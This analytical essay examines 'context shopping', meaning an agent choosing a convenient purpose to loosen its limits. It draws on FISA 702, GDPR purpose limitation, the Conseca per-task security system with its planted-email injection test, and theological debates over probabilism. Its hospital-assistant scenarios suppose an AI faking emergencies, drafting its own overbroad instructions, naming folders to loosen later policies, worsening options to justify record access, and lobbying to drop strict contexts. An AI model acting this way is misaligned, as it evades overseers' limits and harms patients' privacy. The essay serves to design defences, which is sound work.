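Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years without requiring a warrant (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about searches for Americans' information (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and Congress passed a 45-day extension instead (The Washington Times, 2026). On June 11 the House failed to agree on another extension, and the section lapsed the next day.

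The lapse had little immediate effect. In March, the special court had approved a year of surveillance, and the Congressional Research Service explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire and that the repealed rules still govern them. The FBI can therefore keep searching the data under the "solely" standard. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection under these orders must end on March 17, 2027.

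Members of both parties want to restore Section 702, and intelligence officials warn that delay would endanger lives. In November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before officials search for Americans' private messages. The FBI would then have to show a judge evidence about the person whose messages it wanted, so an agent could no longer reach them just by giving the right purpose. Officials could still search foreigners' messages without a court order. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

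If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a FISA order for each target once the current orders expire. But in June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap. The government would then rely on the president's own authority for surveillance that Congress had stopped authorizing.

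## Fixing the purpose before the agent acts

An FBI agent who searches Section 702 data gives his purpose when he already knows whose messages he wants to read. A context lock reverses that order. It fixes the context of an act before the agent knows which context would favour it, in four steps:

1. Someone other than the agent states the purpose of the task.
2. That person, or a system the agent can't alter, records the limits that follow from the purpose.
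3. Only then does the agent see the files, tools and people it will deal with.
4. If the agent later wants a different purpose, someone outside the task has to approve the change.

Suppose a hospital manager tells the assistant to book next month's follow-up appointments. The purpose is scheduling, so the threshold is 20. While doing this, the assistant finds that reading patients' full records would help it predict who will miss an appointment. Opening the records rates 60, which only emergency care permits. Under the lock, the set *R* of contexts the assistant can reach has only one member, so its working threshold *T* stays at 20. The assistant can still argue that missed appointments endanger patients, but it has to persuade somebody else before the threshold changes.

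### Why the order matters

The manager has her own reasons to want a full calendar. If the assistant first reports that the records would help, and she then decides what the task is for, she may well conclude that it has a lot to do with patient safety. She need not lie to do this. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, which is why they register the main outcome of a clinical trial before they have any results. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and claim they had always meant to study whichever one came out well. Fixing a choice too late preserves the advantage, as in *Ferens*, where the governing law became fixed only after the plaintiffs had picked it.

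Assigning a reviewer before anyone knows how lenient she is can make a large difference. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers, it would lower the average threshold from about 58.7 to 40.

However, it is hard to keep people ignorant for long. The hospital's thresholds are no secret, so the manager always knows that emergencies have the loosest one. At first she doesn't know which forbidden acts will turn out to be useful, but she will after assigning the same job fifty times. For routine work, the lock therefore depends mainly on having the purpose stated by someone who gains nothing from a looser limit.

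### Purpose limitation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, partly fixes an organisation's purpose in advance. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. For example, a hospital that wants patients' phone numbers for appointment reminders has to settle on that purpose before it collects any numbers.

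Article 6(4) sets out how to judge a new purpose. Unless the person consents or a law permits the new use, the organisation has to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the person
- whether there are safeguards, such as encryption.

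The hospital could probably use the phone numbers to tell patients that the clinic has moved, but it could not sell the numbers to a chain of gyms.

The GDPR gets the order right, but it lets the organisation that wants the data, here the hospital, write the purpose and make the first judgement about whether a new use is compatible with it. Regulators and courts can overrule the hospital, but usually long afterwards. An organisation that collects data every day also knows that a broad purpose will be useful later, even if it doesn't yet know how.

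A vague purpose can make the rule ineffective. If the hospital collects phone numbers "to improve our services", almost any later use falls within the original purpose, so the compatibility test rarely applies. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European privacy regulators, advised that phrases such as "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail.

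A specific purpose still leaves room for argument about context. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in 2004, holds that information should flow according to the norms of its social setting. When a technology is too new to have norms, the theory starts from those of a similar older setting. Its proponents compared search engines to public libraries, which keep their borrowers' reading private. A search company might prefer to be compared to a shopkeeper who remembers what his customers like. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if courts adopted the theory, this flexibility would favour companies with money and litigation experience, and the law would protect less privacy. This is a prediction about judges who don't yet apply the theory, but Article 6(4) calls for a similar judgement about context, and the company makes it first.

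### Research as the looser context

The GDPR does not treat reusing data for scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose, provided that the organisation applies safeguards such as replacing names with codes. This exception is reasonable, because a doctor who recorded blood pressures in 1990 could not have named the studies that would use them thirty years later. But it also gives anyone who wants to reuse data a reason to present their purpose as research.

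The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would loosen the rules for this context further and might make it easier to qualify for. Reuse for research would count as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) factors. The package would also give the GDPR its first definition of "scientific research", which covers technological development and allows that research "may also aim to further a commercial interest" (quoted in Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

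The campaign group EDRi objects to the combination, warning in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that large companies could use exemptions meant for public-interest research for commercial work, including AI development. For example, a company that had collected messages to handle customers' complaints might train a chatbot on them and call the project research. However, the EU's data protection bodies welcomed a harmonised definition because it would improve legal certainty, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Wyber makes a similar argument against members of the European Parliament who want to delete the definition, since regulators and courts would then have to draw the boundary case by case.

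National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have tried to make it harder for work to qualify as research. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, requires research to be autonomous and independent, follow the systematic methods of its field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. Private companies can still qualify and use the results commercially. Each organisation would assess its own work but would have to support the assessment with the "objective characteristics of the research activity". The draft kept the automatic compatibility, and the Council presidency explained that research would need no additional test.

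This definition would be harder to exploit than the Commission's, because an outsider can check methods and results more easily than aims. A company that wanted to keep everything about its chatbot secret could hardly produce transparent results. To qualify, it would have to change what it does, like the researcher who removed the names from her data. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* also favours a definition based on the nature and methods of research rather than its expected contribution to innovation. The proposal is meant to protect basic and exploratory work, but it would also make the research label harder to misuse.

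By late November 2026, none of these changes had become law. Governments agreed on their position on October 21, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions can start only when the Parliament has agreed on its own position. The Parliament's two lead negotiators had proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows an OECD template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's is limited to autonomous work in the public interest. Other members disagree about whether training an AI system can count as research. On November 27, Science Europe still described the negotiations as upcoming.

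### A security policy for each task

The GDPR relies largely on organisations to respect limits they wrote themselves, but a computer system can enforce limits that the agent had no part in writing. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new security policy for each task an AI agent receives and blocks any action the policy does not allow. A fixed list of permissions can't suit every task well, because deleting emails may be right when the user wants to clear out junk but wrong when she wants a summary.

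A language model writes the policy. It is separate from the planner, the part of the agent that decides what to do, and receives much less information. Its input is the user's request, the instructions for the agent's tools, some example policies, and any information the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this trusted information included the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the contents of emails and files, where an attacker could hide instructions.

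In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The resulting policy lets the agent send email from Alice to addresses at her workplace if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. Each limit comes with a reason in plain English. The developer can ask Alice to approve the policy before the agent starts, or log it so that Alice, the developer or a trusted third party can audit it later.

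An ordinary program then checks each command against the policy before the command runs. The program contains no language model, so the agent can't persuade it. If the program blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else, but it gives up after repeated refusals. Instructions in the agent's own text are much less reliable because an agent may ignore them within a few turns, as Mythos 5 often did.

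Even strict enforcement does not help if the agent controls the fact that a limit refers to. Alice's agent writes its own subject lines, so it can satisfy the condition on them by typing "urgent". It can't get around the condition on recipients this way, because it doesn't control which addresses belong to her workplace.

To evaluate the prototype, Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and averaged the results over five trials. They also planted an email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to go to his address.

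| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, allowing no changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the task was to "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The agent also completed two fewer of the 20 tasks with Conseca. Conseca blocked steps that a task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent often could not find another way to continue.

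These are early results. Tsai and Bagdasarian made up the tasks themselves, and the security test they describe used a single planted email. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably recover from more refusals, but it would also be better at finding actions that a carelessly written policy allowed.

Conseca also assumes that the agent is benign and that any attack comes from outsiders who tamper with what it reads. The evaluation therefore did not test whether the limits hold against an agent that tries to loosen its own policy. The design covers most of the sequence, since the user states the purpose and a separate model sets the limits before the agent starts reading emails. It lacks the last step, because users of the prototype cannot approve an exception when the program refuses an action.

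### Purposes that are too broad

The lock failed on the instruction "Perform the tasks in urgent emails" because that instruction lets anyone who can send Alice an urgent email set the agent's task. The model that wrote the policy could not have done much better, since it had to set the limits without reading the emails. At the hospital, a manager would create the same problem by telling the assistant to do whatever the clinic needs that day.

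The hospital's best reply is to reject any statement of purpose that doesn't settle the limits. It could show the manager's statement to a clerk who knows nothing else about the task and ask her whether the statement permits opening a full medical record. If she can't tell, the manager has to rewrite it.

Narrow purposes lead to more requests for exceptions. Suppose the assistant carries out 200 tasks a day, each with 40 steps, and 5% of the steps fall outside the stated purpose. Someone would have to review 400 requests a day, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute each. That person would probably start approving them without reading them, and the hospital would end up with a log of exceptions too long to audit, like the one Rostad and Edsberg examined. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies written for each task to interrupt users far less than fixed ones do, but they have not tested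 this with users.

### Emergencies in the middle of a task

Suppose the assistant messages a patient about an appointment and she replies that she has chest pain and can't breathe. A doctor would want to know her medical history immediately, but the assistant is still limited to 20.

The hospital can let the assistant raise the alarm without changing the assistant's own threshold. The assistant alerts a nurse, who opens the record herself under the emergency threshold of 80. In the model, the assistant's gain *g* from a false alarm is then close to zero, because a false alarm would not get it the records. A patient who is really in danger also gets attention from somebody qualified to help.

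This reply takes time and depends on a nurse being free. If nobody answers for ten minutes at night, the delay could kill the patient, and no gain in privacy would justify that. A hospital without enough night staff could let the assistant immediately open a short list of allergies and current medicines and send it to the ambulance crew, with a person reviewing every such case the next morning. The assistant would again be deciding what counts as an emergency, but a false claim would give it access only to the list.

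Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest keeping a log that lets users reverse an agent's actions. That would help if the assistant had wrongly cancelled an appointment. But the hospital can't reverse a disclosure once somebody has read the record.

### Large tasks with several purposes

The manager's request to "get the clinic ready for its inspection" might involve arranging appointments, checking bills and reviewing patients' treatment. If she locks the whole job to the purpose of scheduling, the assistant can't check the bills, but if she locks it to billing, the assistant can read more than it should while it arranges appointments. Locking each part to its own purpose works better, but the assistant could still look at a patient's payment history during the billing work, where the threshold is 45, and then use what it learned to decide who gets the best appointments.

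Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden one. Suppose an agent looks up a patient's address, prescriptions, test dates and past clinics, and each lookup has an intrusiveness of 15. The scheduling threshold permits each lookup, but if intrusions simply add up, the four together are as intrusive as opening the full record. Conseca has this weakness because it checks each action without considering earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email is harmless while flooding an inbox is not. They would like policies to cover whole sequences of actions, but such policies are hard to write because sequences can be any length.

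A good reply is to attach the purpose to the data as well as to the task. European law does this in principle, since a phone number that the hospital collected for reminders keeps that purpose when another department gets it. The hospital could give each part of the job to a separate copy of the assistant and let the copies exchange only specified results, such as whether a bill is correct. It could also limit the total intrusion on each patient across the job. Some of the technology already exists. CaMeL, a security system that Tsai and Bagdasarian discuss, tracks which data came from untrusted sources and restricts what an agent can do with them. A hospital could track purposes in a similar way.

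Separation makes the work slower and can hide important information. The copy that checks bills might notice that a patient has been paying for two drugs that are dangerous together, but it could not report this to the copy that reviews treatment unless somebody had put drug interactions on the list of permitted results.

### Agents that draft their own instructions

People often ask an AI assistant to turn a rough idea into a task description. The hospital's assistant might add that it will "review any records relevant to patient safety". This sounds responsible, and the manager may sign it without realizing how much it permits. The assistant would then have chosen the purpose that is recorded as hers.

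Conseca would not catch this, because it trusts whatever the user enters, including text the agent drafted for her. It also trusts file and folder names, and the prototype's agent can create folders. An agent that kept working across tasks could therefore name a folder in a way that loosened its next policy.

The manager would be better protected if she approved the assistant's limits as well as the description. A separate model could derive the limits from her original request, without the assistant's draft as input, and show her plainly whether they allow the assistant to open full records. The hospital could also test the drafts for context shopping by checking whether the phrase about patient safety appears less often when patient safety work has a strict threshold.

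Some agents write task descriptions for other agents. The hospital could then require that no subtask has a higher threshold than the task it came from, so that an agent limited to 20 cannot create a helper limited to 80. But an agent coordinating a large job would need a threshold as high as that of the job's most demanding part, even if the agent itself never had to open a record.

Approving limits is also difficult for the people who most need help with the description. A manager who has never run a billing audit can't judge whether it requires full records, so she may accept whatever the assistant proposes or set limits that make the audit impossible. An experienced billing clerk could check the limits for her, and the hospital could store the description with its approved limits so the clerk doesn't have to repeat the work for the next audit. A person would still have to decide which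 stored description fits the task, because an assistant making that choice could compare their thresholds.

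## Applying the strictest standard

The strictest-context rule permits an act only if the act is permissible in every admissible context, meaning one that the rule's authority would accept as a reasonable way to judge the act. Nobody has to decide which purpose is the real one, so an agent gains nothing by naming a convenient one. Unlike a context lock, the rule therefore doesn't need someone trustworthy to state the purpose before the work starts.

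In the notation of the small model, let *A* be the set of admissible contexts. The rule permits *a* if and only if

*d*(*a*) ≤ *t*(*c*) for every *c* in *A*,

which gives a working threshold of

*T* = min *t*(*c*), taken over every *c* in *A*.

Under the strictest standard, adding a context can only tighten the rule or leave it unchanged, whereas under free choice of context it could only loosen the rule. A generous exception for medical research would therefore not help an assistant that does no research, but it would not help the hospital's researchers either.

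### True on every reading, or on one

Philosophers of vagueness have studied a similar choice between "every" and "at least one". People could make a vague word precise in many ways. For example, "child" could mean anyone under 12, under 14 or under 16. Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on every one. So "a five-year-old is a child" is true, while "a thirteen-year-old is a child" is neither true nor false.

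Under subvaluationism, a statement is true if at least one admissible precise meaning makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false, so the statement about the thirteen-year-old is both true and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, there seems to be no formal reason to prefer either subvaluationism or supervaluationism, but most Western philosophers favour supervaluationism because they dislike contradictions.

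An agent that can pick its context in effect follows a subvaluationist rule, under which one favourable reading is enough to permit an act. The strictest-context rule requires every reading to be favourable, as supervaluationism does. But a supervaluationist can leave disputed cases undecided, whereas a hospital has to answer yes or no. The hospital could equally apply the "every" test to "forbidden" and forbid only what all its contexts forbid, which would bring back the threshold of 80. The strictest-context rule therefore relies on a further assumption, that an act is forbidden when some contexts permit it and others forbid it.

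The analogy is also limited, because the cutoffs of 12, 14 and 16 are rival ways to sharpen one meaning of "child", and nothing in ordinary usage shows which is right. The hospital's contexts are more like "tall for a jockey" and "tall for a basketball player", which are different standards, each correct for its own group. Somebody who had to meet both before counting as tall would have to be tall for a basketball player. Since each of the hospital's contexts has its own correct threshold, the marketing threshold is wrong when a patient is unconscious.

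The comparison supports a narrower rule. If doctors disagree about whether emergency care justifies an intrusion of 75, 80 or 85, the hospital could adopt 75 and still treat its patients. But somebody would first have to establish that there is an emergency, and the strictest-context rule was meant to make that step unnecessary.

### When theologians disagreed

From the late sixteenth century to the early twentieth, Catholic theologians argued over whether a person may follow a lenient authority when a stricter one disagrees. The question came up constantly in confession. A merchant might ask whether he could charge interest on a loan and find respected authors on both sides.

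The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911) explains that, in these debates, an opinion was solidly probable if its arguments or its supporters could win the assent of many prudent people. "Probable" did not refer to a numerical chance. The "safe" opinion was the one that favoured the law, because nobody who followed it could break the law by mistake.

Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar at Salamanca in Spain, set out the doctrine called probabilism in 1577. He taught that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposing opinion is more probable. The doctrine soon became standard, and its rivals differed mainly in how much support they required for the permissive opinion:

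| System | When a person may follow the permissive opinion |
|---|---|
| Laxism | It has slight support |
| Probabilism | It has solid support, even if the strict opinion has more |
| Equiprobabilism | It has about as much support as the strict opinion, if the doubt is whether a law exists |
| Probabiliorism | It has more support than the strict opinion |
| Tutiorism | It is certain, or very nearly so |

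Tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", is close to the strictest-context rule because it forbids an act whenever there is a serious argument against it. Probabilism is closer to free choice among contexts, but it limits the choice to well-supported ones.

Probabilists argued that a doubtful law does not bind. If learned people who have studied a supposed prohibition can't agree that it exists, the lawmaker has not made it clear enough to oblige anyone. They also argued that ordinary people can't tell which of two respectable opinions has slightly better support, so a system that required this would be useless to most of them. Their opponents replied that a law is doubtful only when the arguments on each side are about equal, and that experts have often done the comparison already.

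Critics also objected that probabilism leads easily to laxism. Under the prevailing theory, an opinion could become solidly probable if five or six learned and prudent theologians reached it independently, and they said it was not hard to find that many for a lax view. A fixed number also becomes easier to reach as more authors publish. Suppose each author has an independent 3% chance of endorsing some lax opinion. The chance that at least five endorse it is under 0.1% among 20 authors but about 72% among 200. Probabilists answered that an opinion must also not conflict with official rulings or leave counterarguments unanswered. These conditions help only if someone other than the person who wants the lenient answer checks them.

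Even probabilists applied their doctrine only to whether an act was lawful. They required more certainty when the validity of a sacrament, a goal that a person was obliged to achieve, or someone else's established rights were at stake. A man who was unsure whether he had repaid a debt could not adopt the opinion that he had. On the prevailing view, he owed at least a share of the money proportional to his doubt. A patient's privacy is plausibly an established right too, so a probabilist could consistently refuse to let the hospital assistant rely on a merely probable emergency.

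### Pascal's attack

The mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in a series of satirical letters in 1656 and 1657. He sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement in conflict with the Jesuits. In *Letter V*, his narrator tells a Jesuit that he finds it hard to fast. The Jesuit suggests several excuses, none of which fits, and finally asks whether he has trouble sleeping without supper. The narrator says he does, and the Jesuit fetches a book that exempts him from fasting.

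The Jesuit then explains that a single serious scholar can make an opinion probable. When two scholars disagree, a person "has only to follow the opinion which suits him best." A scholar may even give advice that he believes is false, as long as some learned author considers it probable. One rule quoted in the letter lets a scholar depart from his own opinion when another answer would please the questioner more, which gives him the same incentive as a judge who competes for cases.

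The letter also describes a man who exhausts himself on purpose so he won't have to fast. The author the Jesuit consults excuses him anyway. The hospital assistant that lets a patient collapse to create an emergency uses the same method, with far worse consequences.

In his seventh letter, Pascal attacks "directing the intention", performing a forbidden act while aiming at a permitted purpose. The Church forbade duels, but one author Pascal cites argued that a gentleman who is challenged may walk to the appointed field, intending only to take a stroll, and defend himself if his challenger attacks. The gentleman needs no second authority or false statement, since he changes only what he tells himself he is doing. He would fail Tschantz and colleagues' redundancy test, because walking to the field contributes nothing to his defence and leaves him less safe than staying at home.

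Pascal was a partisan and his Jesuit is a comic character, so the letters are poor evidence of how most confessors behaved. However, Rome later condemned some of the opinions he mocked. The Jesuit in *Letter V* reports that people may sometimes deliberately seek an occasion of sin for their own or a neighbour's benefit. A decree of March 1679 under Pope Innocent XI condemns nearly the same proposition (reprinted in *Denzinger*, a collection of Church documents).

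### Both extremes condemned

The 1679 decree condemned 65 propositions. One was the central claim of laxism, that a person always acts prudently when relying on some probability, however slight. Others excused an act or wish by changing its aim. One of these held that a son could wish for his father's death as long as he wanted the inheritance and not harm to his father.

In 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, the proposition that it is wrong to follow even the most probable of probable opinions. Theologians could still defend milder forms of tutiorism, but they could no longer teach that any remaining doubt makes an act forbidden.

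These condemnations did not rule out the systems in between. Innocent XI favored following the more probable opinion, and in 1680 he ordered the Jesuits to let their members argue for this standard. Probabilists objected that it would intolerably burden anxious people, who would have to weigh every argument exactly before acting. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, they also thought it led to tutiorism, since one can exclude all reasonable danger of wrongdoing only by always taking the safe side.

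Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian, began as a probabiliorist, then defended probabilism, and from about 1762 argued for equiprobabilism, which forbids following the permissive opinion when the strict one is clearly better supported. If the two are about equally supported, the answer depends on what is in doubt. A woman who wonders whether she ever made a vow is free, because no obligation has been established, but if she knows she made one and can't remember whether she has fulfilled it, she is still bound.

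Equiprobabilists supported this with a maxim from property law, that in case of doubt the person in possession has the stronger position. They held that liberty is in possession until someone establishes a law, and that the law is then in possession until someone shows it has ended. Probabilists replied that liberty is always in possession, since a law can bind only someone who was free to begin with. The two schools disagreed about where to put the burden of proof, and its placement also decided the Canadian tax case over *Alta Energy*.

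### Collecting the easiest rulings

Muslim jurists have argued over a similar problem, *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, which means collecting the easiest rulings from different schools of law. Sunni Islam has four main schools, which disagree on many details. IslamWeb's *Guidelines on Following the Four Madhhabs and Moving Between Them* allows a person to follow different schools on different issues, but not to choose the easiest opinion from each out of personal desire. This rule and the test for context shopping both depend on whether the person made the choice for its leniency.

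According to Hadith of the Day, opponents of this restriction argue that anyone may follow a qualified jurist's ruling, because making religious practice easier is a founding principle of Islamic law. Some scholars agree that the Qur'an doesn't rule this out, but forbid it because they fear that people would choose rulings to suit their desires.

A person can also combine rulings within a single act, which is called *talfiq*. Maktabah al-Bakri gives the example of washing before prayer. The Hanafi school does not require a fixed order of steps but requires wiping at least a quarter of the head. The Shafi'i school accepts wiping less than a quarter but requires the order. Someone who ignores the order and wipes less than a quarter has washed in a way that neither school accepts.

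Combining rulings can allow more than the most lenient version of a rule. Suppose the hospital assistant may open a full record for emergency care but must delete its copy within an hour, while for billing it may keep copies for a year but only of charges. If it followed the emergency rule for access and the billing rule for storage, it could keep the full record for a year, which neither context permits. Probabilists also prohibited such combinations. Under their rule, a priest who is unsure whether Friday has ended may not both eat meat because it probably has and postpone Friday's last prayers because it probably hasn't. Supervaluationists likewise require a word to keep the same precise meaning throughout a sentence.

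Requiring one consistent context would prevent such combinations, but the assistant could still choose emergency care for everything. Applying the strictest standard would prevent both. It would require almost no extra effort from the worshipper, who can satisfy both schools by washing in order and wiping the whole head.

### A hospital with a threshold of 5

If the hospital treats all four of its contexts as admissible, the working threshold falls to 5, the threshold for marketing. An assistant doing a billing audit can no longer get full records by claiming an emergency, but a doctor with an unconscious patient can't open them either, because opening them rates 60 for intrusiveness. Even looking up an address to book an appointment, which rates 15, is too intrusive.

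The rule can also forbid every option. Suppose a screen in the waiting room freezes while showing a patient's diagnosis. Leaving it on intrudes on her to degree 30. The assistant can clear it only by opening her full record, which intrudes to degree 60. The assistant has to do one or the other, but both exceed the lowest threshold, 5. This happens whenever even the least intrusive option exceeds the lowest threshold.

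The hospital could break the deadlock by always permitting the assistant to do nothing, but then the assistant could leave the screen on no matter how much it revealed. The hospital could instead require the least intrusive option, which here also means leaving the screen on. This rule is more sensible, but it gives an agent a reason to make the alternatives worse. If the assistant wanted the full record, it could let the screen display the patient's psychiatric history, which might rate 70. Opening the record would then be the least intrusive option left.

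Anyone who can add an admissible context has a veto. If the legal department created a context called "litigation risk" with a threshold of 0, that context would block every act that intrudes on a patient. The department might not mean to obstruct anyone, since a threshold of 0 is reasonable from its own point of view. The strictest form of tutiorism would similarly let one respectable scholar bind everybody, which is the reverse of Pascal's complaint that one scholar could release everybody from a rule.

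The rule also becomes stricter as more people have a say, even if none of them is unreasonable. In the earlier example, the loosest of 20 reviewers averaged about 18.7 above the mean of 40. By symmetry, the strictest averages about 18.7 below it, or 21.3, and the strictest of a thousand would average about 8.

An optimizer facing this rule will argue about which contexts are admissible, since it has no reason to argue about which one its act belongs to. If it can get marketing removed from the hospital's list, the threshold rises from 5 to 20. Removing scheduling as well raises it to 45, and then removing the billing audit raises it to 80. A false claim of an emergency loosens the rule for one request, but a change to the list also loosens it for every later request, so changing the list is worth much more effort to the optimizer.

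Theologians also argued over admissibility. *Letter V* ridicules the authority that Jesuits gave to recent authors. In the 1660s, Pope Alexander VII condemned the proposition that a book by a modern author was enough to make an opinion probable (in Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*). The condemnation made fewer lenient opinions available without settling any particular moral question.

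### Less drastic versions

The hospital could apply the strictest standard only to acts that it can't reverse. The assistant could then book and cancel appointments under ordinary limits. But a disclosure is irreversible, so the rule would still stop the doctor from opening the unconscious patient's record. The rule doesn't account for irreversible harm from not acting, such as the patient's death.

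The strictest standard suits cases where the most cautious option also achieves the purpose. The theologians' exception for sacraments worked better because this was usually true. A priest who doubts whether some liquid is valid for baptism can use plain water. Likewise, the hospital could require the assistant to check a patient's allergy bracelet, if she wears one, before opening her record.

Dropping outlying contexts would weaken the veto. If the hospital ignored the two strictest of its 20 reviewers, the average threshold for an audit would rise from about 21.3 to 28.7. A new reviewer who set a limit of 0 would then lower it only to about 25.9, instead of stopping everything. This works because all the reviewers judge the same purpose, so an extreme answer is some evidence of a mistake.

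Ignoring outliers would work badly for the hospital's four contexts. Ignoring the strictest one raises the threshold only to 20, and ignoring the strictest two raises it to 45, which still stops the doctor. Ignoring the strictest three leaves only emergency care, which restores the assistant's threshold of 80. If "outlying" means furthest from the middle of the group, the context to drop is emergency care itself. Its threshold is far from the others because emergencies are unusual, not because of a mistake.

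It is better to treat the strictest standard as a default that applies until someone other than the agent establishes a looser context. The assistant's threshold starts at 5. It rises to 20 when the manager assigns the assistant to book appointments, and to 80 only when a nurse confirms an emergency. In Liguori's sense, the strict rule is in possession, and whoever wants more access has to displace it. Adding a strict context can no longer block access permanently, because the threshold depends on the context that someone has established.

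Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 claims of an emergency in a year, of which 950 are genuine. The strictest standard, applied without exception, would block all 50 false claims and all 950 genuine ones. A nurse who wrongly accepts 5% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine ones would let through two or three false claims and refuse 19 genuine ones. Her mistakes could still be fatal, so a doctor should be able to ask for an immediate second opinion. The assistant should not be able to, because it could keep asking until somebody agreed.

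This version brings back some of the earlier problems. The assistant may choose which nurse to ask, or write the summary she relies on. A nurse may also be too strict if the hospital blames her for every improper disclosure but rarely notices harm from a delay. The hospital would need to assign the nurse itself, let her see the patient or the monitor directly, and review her refusals as well as her approvals.

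Sometimes the nurse won't be able to tell in time whether the emergency is real. Under the rule for doubtful debts, a debtor who could not settle the doubt paid part of the money. The nurse could make a similar compromise by releasing only the short list of allergies and medicines until she finds out.
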